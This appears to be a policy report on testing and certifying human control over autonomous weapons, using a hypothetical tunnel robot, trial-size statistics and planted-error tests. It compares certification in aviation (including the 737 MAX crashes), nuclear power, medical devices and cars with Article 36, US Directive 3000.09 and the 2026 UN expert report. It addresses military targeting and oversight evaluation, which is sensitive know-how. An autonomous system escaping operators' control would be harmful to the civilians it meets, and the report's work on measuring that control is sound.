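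van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, looked for a way to measure control itself. They simulated an emergency unit during a pandemic. Experienced ambulance nurses played the doctor and worked with an artificial agent to send each arriving patient to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There were too few resources to follow every medical guideline, so the team had to make moral choices under time pressure. The researchers compared three ways of dividing the work, which gave the agent different amounts of autonomy. In one, the nurse made every decision and the agent only gave advice. The nurses thought aloud during the task and gave interviews about it.

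They felt in control of the team's moral conduct when they could quickly see the consequences of its decisions, but less in control and less responsible when the consequences emerged much later. The same could happen with any system that people control mainly by setting limits in advance. The officer who restricts the tunnel robot the day before may have more influence over a shot than the operator does, yet feel less responsible for it.

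The nurses made little use of the agent's explanations during the task but afterwards called them useful. The researchers suspect that the nurses were short of time or trusted the agent too much. Evaluators who relied only on interviews might therefore conclude that the tunnel robot's explanations helped operators who never read them.

van der Waa and colleagues propose measuring control by three things: how much control people experience, whether the team's behaviour follows explicit ethical guidelines, and whether it matches people's moral values. Researchers could assess the last by asking people whether they found the team's behaviour ethically appropriate. The experiment explored only experienced control. Under this proposal a machine may act entirely alone, as long as it behaves well and people feel in control because, for instance, they gave it instructions beforehand.

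A system could score well on all three even if its operator had no influence. Suppose the tunnel robot's stop button has a broken wire, but the robot behaves perfectly throughout the test. The operator never needs the button, reports feeling fully in control, and approves of everything the robot did. The researchers expected a subtler mismatch between experience and influence. They predicted that nurses who made every decision with the agent's advice would feel completely in control, but that the advice would bias them without their knowing it.

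How much control operators feel they have is still worth recording, because an operator who doesn't feel responsible may stop paying attention. Evaluators can compare this feeling with the share of planted errors each operator stops. An operator who feels in full control but stops few errors needs different help from one who stops most of them but feels helpless.

### Proofs, simulations and live tests

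A failure may depend on an unlikely sequence of commands, an unusual scene, or mud in the wrong place. Evaluators need different methods to find these different kinds of failure.

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for checking a model of a system in every state it can reach, instead of in a sample. Suppose the robot's firing logic depends on 20 true-or-false conditions, such as whether the link is up and whether an approval has arrived. A computer can check all 2^20 (about a million) combinations, and it might find a sequence that no tester thought to try. For example, the operator approves a shot, the link drops, the operator decides against the shot, and the robot reconnects and acts on the old approval. After correcting this, engineers could prove that no sequence of events leads to a shot without an approval from the previous 15 seconds.

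The proof would be about the model, so it would hold for the robot only if the model describes the robot correctly. The proof also couldn't establish that the person in the picture is a fighter or that the operator looked at the picture. Proofs are most useful for planning and control algorithms, whose rules engineers can write down. Evaluators mostly have to run trials to learn how often a deep-learning program mistakes a stick for a rifle.

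Simulators can provide those trials in large numbers. Evaluators can repeat a roof collapse or a three-second delay hundreds of times without hurting anyone. But simulated dust may be less severe than real dust, and operators know that nobody will die. Simulating the operators as well would cut the cost further, but Bean and colleagues found that tests with an AI playing the patient poorly predicted how real people would do with an AI medical assistant. Simulated operators can help find faults, but evaluators shouldn't use them to estimate how often real operators will fail.

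Live tests show how far to trust the simulator. The robot carries an unloaded weapon through a real tunnel, and actors play the fighters and civilians. Suppose operators typically take 6 seconds to decide in the simulator but 11 seconds in the same situations in the real tunnel. If the robot allows 15 seconds, many operators who were comfortably within the limit in the simulator may exceed it in the tunnel. A few live runs can reveal a difference that large, but they can't measure how often rare failures occur. After 16 missions without a failure, evaluators could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about 17%.

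### How many trials are enough?

If a joint system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that n trials produce no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Evaluators therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 6,000 without an error to show that the robot's error rate is below the maker's claimed 1 in 2,000. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so they need about 4,700 trials in total to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

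Trials with the same operator are not independent. Someone who misreads one blurred picture is likely to misread the next. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between operators. If k operators do m trials each, the effective number of trials is roughly

n_eff = k·m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

With 30 operators, 100 trials each and a ρ of 0.05, the effective number of independent trials is 3,000 / 5.95, or about 504. The bound is then 3/504, or about 0.6%, which is about six times the bound from 3,000 independent trials.

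| Operators | Trials each | Total trials | Effective trials (ρ = 0.05) | 95% bound with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | about 504 | about 0.6% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 30,000 | about 589 | about 0.5% |
| 100 | 30 | 3,000 | about 1,224 | about 0.25% |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | about 2,069 | about 0.15% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | about 0.1% |

Running ten times as many trials with the same 30 operators hardly changes the result, because the effective number of trials can't exceed k/ρ, which is 600. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at this correlation, evaluators need more than 150 operators, or about 179 if each does 100 trials. An army with only 40 trained operators therefore can't show it this way.

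The value of ρ is also uncertain. When no trial fails, the results can't show whether failures cluster among a few operators, so evaluators have to take ρ from other tests. The formula is also only approximate for rare failures. Failures can cluster by place too, so 3,000 trials in four tunnels may reveal little about a fifth. Jiang and colleagues' study had 27 people and four tunnels, or 108 runs if each person supervised all four. That is a reasonable size for exploring how people make decisions, but even with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been about 3%.

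Planted errors make the task more manageable. Suppose that in dusty air the robot wrongly identifies 2% of civilians as fighters, and operators fail to stop 15% of these errors. The joint system would then wrongly shoot 0.02 × 0.15, or 0.3%, of the civilians it meets. Evaluators can estimate the 2% by testing the robot alone, and the 15% from a few hundred planted errors, which takes far fewer operator-hours than waiting for wrongful shots to occur. Both figures must come from the same conditions. The operator looks through the robot's camera, so the dust that causes the robot's errors also makes them harder for the operator to notice. If operators miss 15% of errors in clear air but 60% in dust, the system would wrongly shoot 1.2% of the civilians it meets in dust.

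### From results to a certificate

Suppose the published threshold allows wrongful shots in at most 1% of trials and requires operators to stop at least 75% of planted errors. Thirty operators complete 3,000 ordinary trials in clear air without a wrongful shot. In separate trials, they stop 170 of 200 planted errors, or 85%. After accounting for similarities between trials by the same operator, the evaluators can be 95% confident that the rate of wrongful shots is below about 0.6% and that operators stop more than about 80% of planted errors, so the system passes both parts of the threshold.

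If the threshold for wrongful shots had been 0.1%, the same results would not show whether the system met it, because the test would have been too small. Whoever carries the burden of proof would then have to pay for more trials or accept that the robot stays out of service.

A maker might repeat the test until it goes well. Suppose the true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000. The chance of getting through 3,000 independent trials without a failure is about 5%. If the maker runs the full set of trials ten times, the chance of at least one run without a failure is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Evaluators therefore have to fix the number of trials in advance and publish every attempt. They should also decide beforehand what counts as a failure, because after a wrongful shot it is tempting to call it operator error and remove the trial. Operator error is part of what a test of the joint system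 is meant to measure.

The certificate should describe the conditions as carefully as the result. It might cover soldiers with at least 20 hours of training, each operating one robot with version 4 software, in unlit tunnels of up to 300 metres with clear air and a working link. It should also list the conditions that the evaluators left out or in which the system failed, such as dust, several robots and the prototype. A commander at the entrance to a dusty tunnel would then know that the 0.6% figure doesn't apply there.

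### How long does a result last?

The robot, its operators and the places where they work will all change after the test. Calvert distinguishes explicit changes, which people such as designers and regulators decide to make, from implicit ones, which happen as a machine or a person learns. A software update has a date and a version number, so it can trigger a retest automatically, but there is no such record when operators gradually stop reading part of the screen.

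| Trigger | What may have changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | The robot's errors, or the timing and wording of its prompts | Proofs and machine tests every time; trials with operators if their task, their screen or the robot's error rate changes |
| New operators | Skill and training | The main scenarios, with a sample of the newcomers |
| Operators stop fewer planted errors | Habits learned on the job | Training, then the trials in which they did worst |
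| New kind of tunnel or enemy tactic | The conditions on which the certificate depends | Live runs first, to check whether the simulator still predicts them |
| Wrongful shot or near miss | Confidence that the original test covered the right things | The same events, with other operators |

An update that makes the robot more accurate may still require new trials with operators. Suppose it cuts the robot's error rate from 2% to 0.2%, and operators who now rarely see an error stop only 40% of them instead of 85%. Wrongful shots fall from 0.3% to 0.12%, but the system now fails the requirement that operators stop 75% of errors. If a damaged sensor pushes the robot's error rate back up, operators will be less able to stop the additional errors.

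Staff turnover can make a certificate outdated even if the robot never changes. If a third of the operators leave each year, more than half of those employed at the time of the test will be gone after two years. A certificate for a role can stay valid if new operators get the same training and a sample of them do about as well as their predecessors.

To detect habits, a unit could plant errors in its routine training. Suppose it plants 20 a month, and its operators stopped 85% in the original test. If they are still that good, they will stop 13 or fewer in only about 2% of months, so a score that low would be a good reason to retest them. If their true rate has fallen to 60%, they will score that low in about three months out of four. The unit would probably notice a decline that large within a month or two, but a small one could take much longer to detect. If operators can tell training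 from real missions, the unit also can't learn from planted errors in training how they behave on real missions.

A robot that keeps learning in the field is harder to test because it may change between monthly checks. The army could turn learning off during missions and treat each new version as a software update. Miller's ethical neglect tolerance sets how long a machine can run between checks during a mission, but that interval could also become outdated as the robot learns.

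According to GovConExec, HFM-330 concluded that keeping meaningful human control requires continuous attention throughout a system's life. Someone has to be responsible for this. The unit using the robot will notice changes first, but it has a reason not to report them because it loses the robot during a retest. Giving the certificate a fixed expiry date protects against this, since it would lapse even if nobody reported a change.

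## Which industries already approve people and machines together?

Aviation, nuclear power, medicine and the car industry all rely on machines that are safe only if people use them properly, but none of them certifies a particular crew and its machine as one unit. Regulators approve equipment for use by qualified people, usually after some people have tried it, and license the users separately or not at all.

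| Industry | What the regulator approves | Who takes part in the tests | What counts as passing | Separate approval of the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | The aircraft design, including the minimum crew | Usually three to five crews | Trained crews can do every task and manage the errors they are likely to make | Pilot licence, plus a rating for that type of aircraft |
| Nuclear power (US) | The plant design, including the control room | Licensed operators in a simulated control room | Crews meet pass/fail criteria that the applicant set beforehand | Operator licence |
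| Medical devices | The device, for an intended use | Typical users, in the US at least 15 of each kind | The remaining risk from users' errors is acceptable | A professional licence that doesn't cover the device, or none for patients |
| Cars | The type of vehicle | Test drivers, and sometimes a sample of ordinary drivers | Controls, warnings and driver monitoring meet the rules | A general driving licence |

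### Airliners

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an airliner's design by issuing a type certificate. It approves the pilots by issuing licences and type ratings, which show that a pilot has trained and passed a test on that type of aircraft. An FAA framework for aircraft automation also separates the two, with one set of criteria for approving automated systems and another for the pilots who use them.

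Rule 25.1302 (*Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* in the eCFR) connects the two approvals. The manufacturer must show that qualified pilots trained on the flight-deck equipment can safely perform all the tasks it is meant for, both with each system individually and with the systems in combination. The equipment must behave predictably, give the crew the information they need, and let them intervene in a way that suits the task. As far as practicable, it must also help them manage errors the manufacturer can reasonably expect. The rule covers mostly the same topics as NATO's six dimensions of control and, like the NATO requirements, sets no figures.

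A second rule, 25.1523, comes closer to approving people and machine together. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Minimum flight crew* (2014) requires the manufacturer to establish how many people are needed to fly the aircraft safely, considering each person's workload, how easily they can reach and use the controls, and the kind of flying. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for determining minimum flight crew* (2011) lists six kinds of work to consider, from controlling the flight path to making command decisions. The FAA's *AC 25.1523-1* (1993) also applies the procedure to later modifications that would reduce the crew or add substantially to anyone's workload. The approval specifies the size of the crew but not who its members are.

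Manufacturers test designs with pilots in simulators and aircraft. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) recommends three to five crews for a certification test, including the regulator's own. It advises excluding test pilots who helped develop the design or write the scenarios, and including among the others some pilots near the minimum legal experience and some with more than 3,000 flight hours.

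If five crews all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, so such a test can expose a bad design but can't measure how often crews will fail. GAMA also wants participants to have enough training to rule out lack of training as the cause of any problem. That makes design faults easier to identify, but it doesn't show how the design will work for poorly trained pilots.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

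Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, and they tended to push the nose up when the plane flew at a steep angle to the airflow. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, a horizontal surface at the tail. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, MCAS operated when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from either of two angle sensors could trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse it with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, it pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

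Boeing rated an unintended activation as a "major" hazard, which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". These ratings determine how strict the requirements for equipment, procedures and training are. Boeing's rating rested on four assumptions about pilots, all consistent with FAA rules and guidance:

- They would readily recognise the problem and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way.
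- Countering it would take no exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised.

Boeing put pilots in a simulator to assess the hazard, and did so again after deciding in 2016 to extend MCAS to lower speeds. The testers made the stabilizer move as MCAS would have, but they didn't simulate a failed sensor, so the pilots faced none of the other warnings that such a failure causes.

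On a real flight, a false reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and the captain's airspeed and altitude displays disagreed with the first officer's. One Lion Air crew faced all this and landed safely. They noticed that the aircraft was pushing its own nose down and switched off the electric trim (the motor that moves the stabilizer). When they switched it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so they switched it off again and adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight.

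A different crew flew the same aircraft on 29 October 2018. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered every push but only partly countered the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

Nine days later the FAA ordered an expanded procedure, with a description of the symptoms and an instruction to switch off the electric trim and leave it off. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same kind of failure. They discussed the cutout switches and, according to the flight data, apparently used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact the electric trim was evidently on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crash killed all 157 people aboard.

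The NTSB found that the three crews had responded differently and that none had responded as Boeing assumed. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It also faulted the certification process, because FAA guidance let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly and gave no clear direction on multiple alerts. In 2002, a joint FAA and industry study had warned that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

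An inspector looking only at the machine could have objected that a single false reading could activate MCAS repeatedly. But the "major" rating rested partly on an assumption about how pilots would respond, and testing that assumption required putting pilots through the whole failure.

### What changed after the crashes

Boeing changed the software so that it depended less on the pilots' response. Air101 (2019) reported an FAA official's testimony that the new MCAS would not operate if the two sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more. It could operate only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020 and required new pilot training.

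Congress changed the approval process a month later with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* describes the act as requiring major changes at the FAA. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Cantwell, *Aircraft Certification, Safety and, Accountability*, the FAA may not delegate certification of critical features such as flight controls until it has checked all the assumptions about people. Pilots with different levels of experience, from American and foreign airlines, must take part in operational evaluations. Manufacturers also may not offer customers rebates that depend on how much training pilots will need.

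Safety assessments of significant changes to an existing airliner must now allow for "realistic pilot response times". The bill text (U.S. Congress, 2020) does not set a time in seconds and leaves the details to FAA regulations. This is probably sensible because a realistic time depends on the failure, but someone still has to measure how long pilots take to respond.

Progress on the details has been slow. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a broad revision of the rules for assessing aircraft systems, lists four NTSB recommendations that it addresses. They date from 1999, 2002 and 2014, before either crash. Also in 2024, a human-factors subcommittee advising the agency was still urging it to start research on standards for new crew-alerting systems (FAA, 2024). GAMA wrote in December 2025 that regulators' guidance called for representative pilots but gave no detailed criteria for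 choosing them.

### Nuclear control rooms

American nuclear regulators go furthest in testing people and equipment as one system. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012) sets out what US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff should look for when a company applies for a plant licence or design approval. One requirement is integrated system validation, a method described earlier in *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997). Crews work through scenarios in a simulated control room, and evaluators judge whether the hardware, software, procedures and people together keep the plant safe.

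The NRC expects the scenarios to include normal operation, equipment failures and severe accidents. Some should give the crew a sudden burst of signals after a quiet period, and others should provoke mistakes to test whether the crew recover. The company should not favour scenarios that are easy to run, familiar from textbooks or likely to end well.

One hard case is a ruptured steam generator tube when the radiation monitors that would normally reveal it have failed. The crew have to infer the cause from slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other explanations. Boeing's simulator tests left out this kind of compound failure.

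The participants should be licensed operators, not trainers or engineers. The company should exclude anyone from the design organisation, anyone who took part in an earlier evaluation, and crews chosen because they perform well. It trains the participants until their performance stops improving, without using the test scenarios. The evaluators may work for the same company as the designers, provided they have never been on the design team.

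Before the test, the company states which measures decide whether the design passes and which only help to explain the results. The NRC accepts four bases for a criterion: an engineering requirement, one existing system known to be acceptable, the record of many earlier systems, or expert judgement. The standards for good-enough control are similarly either fixed limits or comparisons. If crews miss a pass/fail criterion, the company must resolve the problem before the NRC accepts the design, usually by changing the design and repeating the type of evaluation that exposed the problem.

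The company must also document what the test could not reproduce. For example, plant operators in a simulator don't have to choose between safety and producing electricity.

The test covers people and equipment together, but the NRC approves the design. The crews tested are a sample of the people who will run the plant, and other rules govern operators' licences and periodic retraining. Plant changes that alter operators' tasks or workload can require a new validation, but replacing one licensed operator with another does not.

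### Medical devices

Regulators approve a medical device for an intended use, such as helping radiologists find tumours. In its 2016 guidance on human factors, the US Food and Drug Administration asks manufacturers to test the final design under realistic conditions with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. These people should not normally be the manufacturer's own employees. The manufacturer investigates the errors people make on critical tasks and has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, but the agency sets no required success rate. If all 15 people avoid a particular error, the true error rate could still be as high as 18%.

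The method suits devices such as infusion pumps, where a nurse might press the wrong button. But a doctor using AI may operate the software correctly and still accept a wrong answer, which is a form of automation bias.

In 2021, regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain agreed on ten principles for medical devices that use machine learning. The seventh focuses on the performance of the human-AI team, according to *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024), from the British regulator, the MHRA. The current international version is the International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). It says evaluators should assess how well people and the AI work together where they will use it, "rather than just the device in isolation". Evaluators should consider users' expertise, their understanding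 of the model's limitations, and the risk that they will rely on it too much.

This is the clearest endorsement of joint evaluation in any of the four industries, but it is a principle rather than a test. The IMDRF presents the document as a call to action and gives no number of participants or threshold. It also doesn't specify whether the doctor and AI have to outperform the doctor alone, the AI alone, or both. Vaccaro and her colleagues found that the average human-AI pair outperforms the human alone but does worse than the better partner alone. A draft of the IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) builds on the principles and covers devices over their whole life.

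Even under the new wording, regulators still assess the device. A radiologist has a medical licence, but no regulator examines the radiologist on that particular program, and patients who use a device at home need no licence. The IMDRF principles instead rely on telling users what the device is for, how well it performs for different groups of patients, and where it is known to fail.

### Cars

Most people take one driving test, often as teenagers, and may then drive almost any car, so engineers have to design for a very wide range of drivers. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars, engineers rate the hazards that a malfunction could cause on three scales. Severity is how badly people could be hurt, exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction could cause harm, and controllability is how likely the driver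 and others nearby are to avoid the harm by reacting in time.

A fault in a steering system could pull a car into the next lane on a motorway. Motorway driving is common and the harm could be fatal, so exposure and severity both get the highest rating. The safety requirements then depend on controllability, and level D is the strictest.

| Controllability class | Share of people who can usually avoid the harm | Safety level required in this example |
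|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | At least 99% | B |
| C2, normally controllable | At least 90% | C |
| C3, difficult to control | Less than 90% | D |

The better people are at compensating for a fault, the less demanding the machine's requirements are. Boeing's "major" rating worked the same way. In both industries, manufacturers have a reason to estimate human ability optimistically, because doing so can directly lower the engineering standard.

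Engineers often base the rating on experience, but they can also test it. ISO 26262 treats a test in which all 20 drivers succeed as adequate support for C2. That result shows with 95% confidence only that at least about 86% of drivers would succeed, slightly short of the 90% in the definition. Demonstrating C1 this way would take about 300 drivers without a failure, which is rarely practical. The standard also assumes that the driver has a licence, isn't tired and obeys the law. The standard is voluntary, so the rating is the manufacturer's own estimate unless a regulator examines it.

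ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but driver assistance can be dangerous even when it works well, because drivers stop paying attention. UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that help to steer, brake and accelerate while the driver remains responsible. Authorities that apply it approve a vehicle type after auditing the manufacturer's safety work and testing the car on tracks and public roads. The car must monitor drivers and warn them if they look away for more than about five seconds. If they ignore repeated warnings, the car must stop itself.

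The regulation therefore requires the system to keep checking whether the driver is paying attention, which rule 25.1302 doesn't require of a flight deck. The check is crude, since a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. Nobody has to test whether buyers understand the system before they drive away.

### Two approvals instead of one

A strict joint certificate would cover a machine together with named people, or people with a stated qualification, and would lapse if either changed. None of the four industries issues one. Aviation and nuclear power approve people and machines separately, but the two approvals are closely connected. Evaluators test the aircraft or control room with a sample of qualified people, and examiners test each pilot or operator on equipment similar to what they will use. Neither approval tests a particular crew in the particular cockpit they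 will use.

This arrangement avoids the main practical problem with certifying a crew, because a pilot with the right rating can replace another without a new test of the aircraft. It works only if training gives pilots the abilities that the designers assumed. The MAX pilots were licensed and the aircraft was certified, but neither approval included a test of how a crew would respond when a sensor failure activated MCAS. Somebody has to compare the assumptions behind the two approvals, so the most important of Congress's reforms is probably its requirement that the FAA check them.

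The connection is weaker in medicine and weaker still in cars, where a driving licence is not evidence that a person can use a particular system. Whoever approves the equipment then has to allow for everyone who might use it.

### How far the comparison extends to weapons

A naval gun such as Goalkeeper, defending a ship in open water, is a good candidate for the nuclear method. The crew work at a fixed console, incoming missiles follow known physics, and it is usually clear whether the defence succeeded. An armed force could validate the console with a sample of crews and qualify each operator separately, and some probably do already. The method is much less suited to a robot searching a town.

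One reason is that the civilian tests don't include an opponent. Rule 25.1302 excludes errors made with malicious intent or under duress. The NRC's scenario conditions include failures, accidents and heavy workloads, but not attempts to deceive the crew. Suppose a fault occurs by chance once in 100,000 hours and crews mishandle it half the time, causing one accident every 200,000 hours. If an enemy can cause the fault at will, half the attempts will succeed, and the original calculation no longer predicts the accident rate. Exposure ratings like those in ISO 26262 would be misleading for the same reason.

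Aviation can tolerate small certification tests partly because airliners then fly constantly, carry data recorders, and are investigated when they crash. The MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, exposed a false assumption within five months. A weapon, by contrast, may sit in storage for years and then be used intensively for a few days. Its operators may repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anyone has analysed the first one.

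Nuclear power is a better guide to rare events because it has to rely on simulators. The NRC wants the simulator to use an accurate model of the plant. Engineers can build one because they understand how water and steam behave, but there is no comparable model of how frightened families react when a robot enters their street.

Success is also harder to define in the use of force. Experts broadly agree on what counts as a safe landing or a safely cooled reactor, but competent military lawyers with all the facts may disagree about whether a strike that killed an enemy commander and two passers-by was lawful. Evaluators could score operators on narrower tasks, such as noticing that someone is surrendering, but a good score on those tasks would not establish whether they use force well.

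General-purpose AI presents a milder version of this problem. Medical approval depends on an intended use, and the IMDRF principles stress that describing one is more important for generative AI. They also acknowledge that demonstrating how such a device performs may be fundamentally harder, and that the methods are still maturing. A chatbot that answers any question has no finite list of scenarios to sample. A regulator could approve it for a particular use, such as advising adults whether a symptom needs urgent care, but the approval wouldn't cover anything else people ask it.

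Secrecy limits what others can learn from failures. The public knows what Boeing assumed about pilots because an independent board examined the company's safety analysis and published its findings. Industry built on those findings when GAMA (2023) sorted the recommendations from several investigations into twelve topics, which led to its later paper on choosing test pilots. By contrast, the Pentagon had still not released its findings on the Minab school strike almost nine months later.

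Evaluations can be partly independent even when they are secret. A defence ministry could adopt the NRC's rule that evaluators must never have worked on the design, and use staff with security clearances. Aviation's division of roles would be harder to reproduce. One company builds the airliner, another employs the pilots, a regulator approves both, and a separate board investigates crashes. An armed force may specify the weapon, train the operators, accept the test results and investigate its own accidents. If it wrongly assumes that operators will step in within three seconds, there may be nobody outside the organisation who can find out.

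## What do weapons law and AI law evaluate now?

None of the main legal instruments on autonomous weapons and high-risk AI explicitly requires anyone to show how well people and machines perform together. All of them address the machine first, but they differ in what they require of its users. The most detailed requirements for weapons are in an internal policy of the US Department of Defense, not in a treaty.

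### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons. The protocol prescribes no procedure and doesn't require states to publish the results.

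The argument for including operators and procedures starts from the distinction between "means", the weapons and equipment that forces fight with, and "methods", the way they use them. The drafters listed methods alongside weapons and asked about a weapon's use, which involves people. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews accordingly holds that reviewers can't assess a weapon separately from how forces expect to use it. The Goalkeeper gun's automatic mode, for example, may be lawful over open water and unlawful in a crowded harbour. If a weapon relies on an operator to refuse wrong targets, the reviewer also needs to know whether operators do refuse them.

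In the opposing argument, a "method" is a tactic, such as starving a town or pretending to surrender, and an operator isn't a tactic. Reviewers consider a weapon's normal expected use and don't have to foresee every misuse. Other articles of the protocol deal with people. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on attacks to take precautions, and Article 87 requires commanders to prevent violations and make sure their troops know the law. If a crew's skill were part of the weapon, an armed force might need a new legal review every time it shortened a training course.

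The opposing argument works well for a rifle, whose lawfulness doesn't depend on who holds it, but badly for a weapon that is lawful only if somebody vetoes its mistakes. To determine the "normal expected use" of such a weapon, reviewers have to predict how people will behave. Article 36 doesn't require them to base that prediction on a test. They could assume that trained operators will respond as intended, as Boeing assumed of its pilots. They could also approve a weapon on conditions, such as that crews use its automatic mode only at sea, but someone else would have to check that crews obey.

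The boundary of the weapon can be just as hard to draw. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have been part of the weapon under earlier UN drafts, which required "functional integration". The definition that a UN expert group adopted in September 2026 refers more loosely to weapons and technological components "operating together".

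Sari argues that, read literally, this may include any sensor or software merely capable of contributing to an autonomous attack, which states might then have to review under Article 36. The sensor that finds the target in a network may change from day to day, so reviewers can't necessarily know in advance which combination will be used. Sari doubts whether states intended this.

### US Directive 3000.09

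Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Designers must make it possible for the people who command and operate a weapon to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The requirement covers whether the design makes judgment possible, not whether anyone then judges well. American officials have told the UN talks that "appropriate" is a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the circumstances, which leaves it about as open as the brackets in NATO's sample requirements.

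The testing provisions come closer to evaluating the human and machine together. Developers have to verify and validate the hardware and software, test the weapon in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, and look for unanticipated behaviour. The weapon must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended, or else stop or ask for further input. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface easily, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures to switch functions on and off. If the system changes, testers have to check that its safety features still work.

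Soldiers normally take part in some of these tests. US law defines an operational test as a field test, under realistic combat conditions, of whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". The finding is still about the equipment. Testers could plant errors to see how many the soldiers stop, but the directive doesn't require this or set a minimum for how many they must stop.

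The training provisions cover the human half of the joint system. The armed services must establish training, doctrine and procedures for each weapon and review them periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what its autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. A service could therefore comply by testing the weapon well and training the people who use it, without measuring how much control those people have over it.

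Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some weapons that operators supervise, including those that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks by engaging equipment such as incoming missiles. These weapons have a long record and a narrow task, but their operators may have only seconds to step in, so evidence about how operator and weapon perform together would be especially useful.

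The directive's scope was still in dispute in 2026. That July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions should be updated because no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. New definitions could change which weapons need senior approval, but they wouldn't by themselves add a test of operators.

### What the UN expert group adopted

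On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, the Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report containing a "set of elements" for a possible international instrument. The group agreed on the wording of the elements, but they are not law. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said hours before the adoption that it read "must" in the text as restating obligations each state already had.

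According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts weapons that can't comply. Robert in den Bosch, chair of the GGE on LAWS, told a later meeting that the report also specifies how people exercise control (the transcript is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). In his account, the report's measures for reducing risk over a weapon's life are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Context enters his account through this requirement. An earlier draft, the group's *Rolling text* (2025), had called directly for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

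The definition, by contrast, is based on the machine. The chair recorded before the adoption that it depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He also explained that an exception for a "specific group of targets" can apply if the people planning an attack have themselves identified a particular formation, but not if they enter a category, such as tanks, and the weapon selects which tanks to attack.

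Software such as Maven appears to fall outside the definition when people approve the targets it finds. The bombing of the Chinese embassy would also have fallen outside it. The rules would therefore not cover some of the cases where the joint performance of people and software matters most.

Negotiators removed a lot of text in the last week of negotiations. The table compares drafts from June to early September with the adopted report, as described by Human Rights Watch and *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21).

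| Subject | Drafts, June to early September 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Applicable law | International law in general | The law of armed conflict |
| Design and development | Covered | No reference |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Required | No reference |
| Weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit | Ban on their use | No such clause |
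| Changes to an existing weapon's targeting functions | New review for compliance with the law | No such clause |
| Number of attacks the weapon may make by itself | Limited | No such limit |

한겨레21 also lists a deleted rule that only people may substantially change a weapon's target or mission parameters. Türkiye was still explaining how it interpreted a paragraph on mission parameters a few hours before the adoption, so either the rule was deleted very late or some weaker wording survived.

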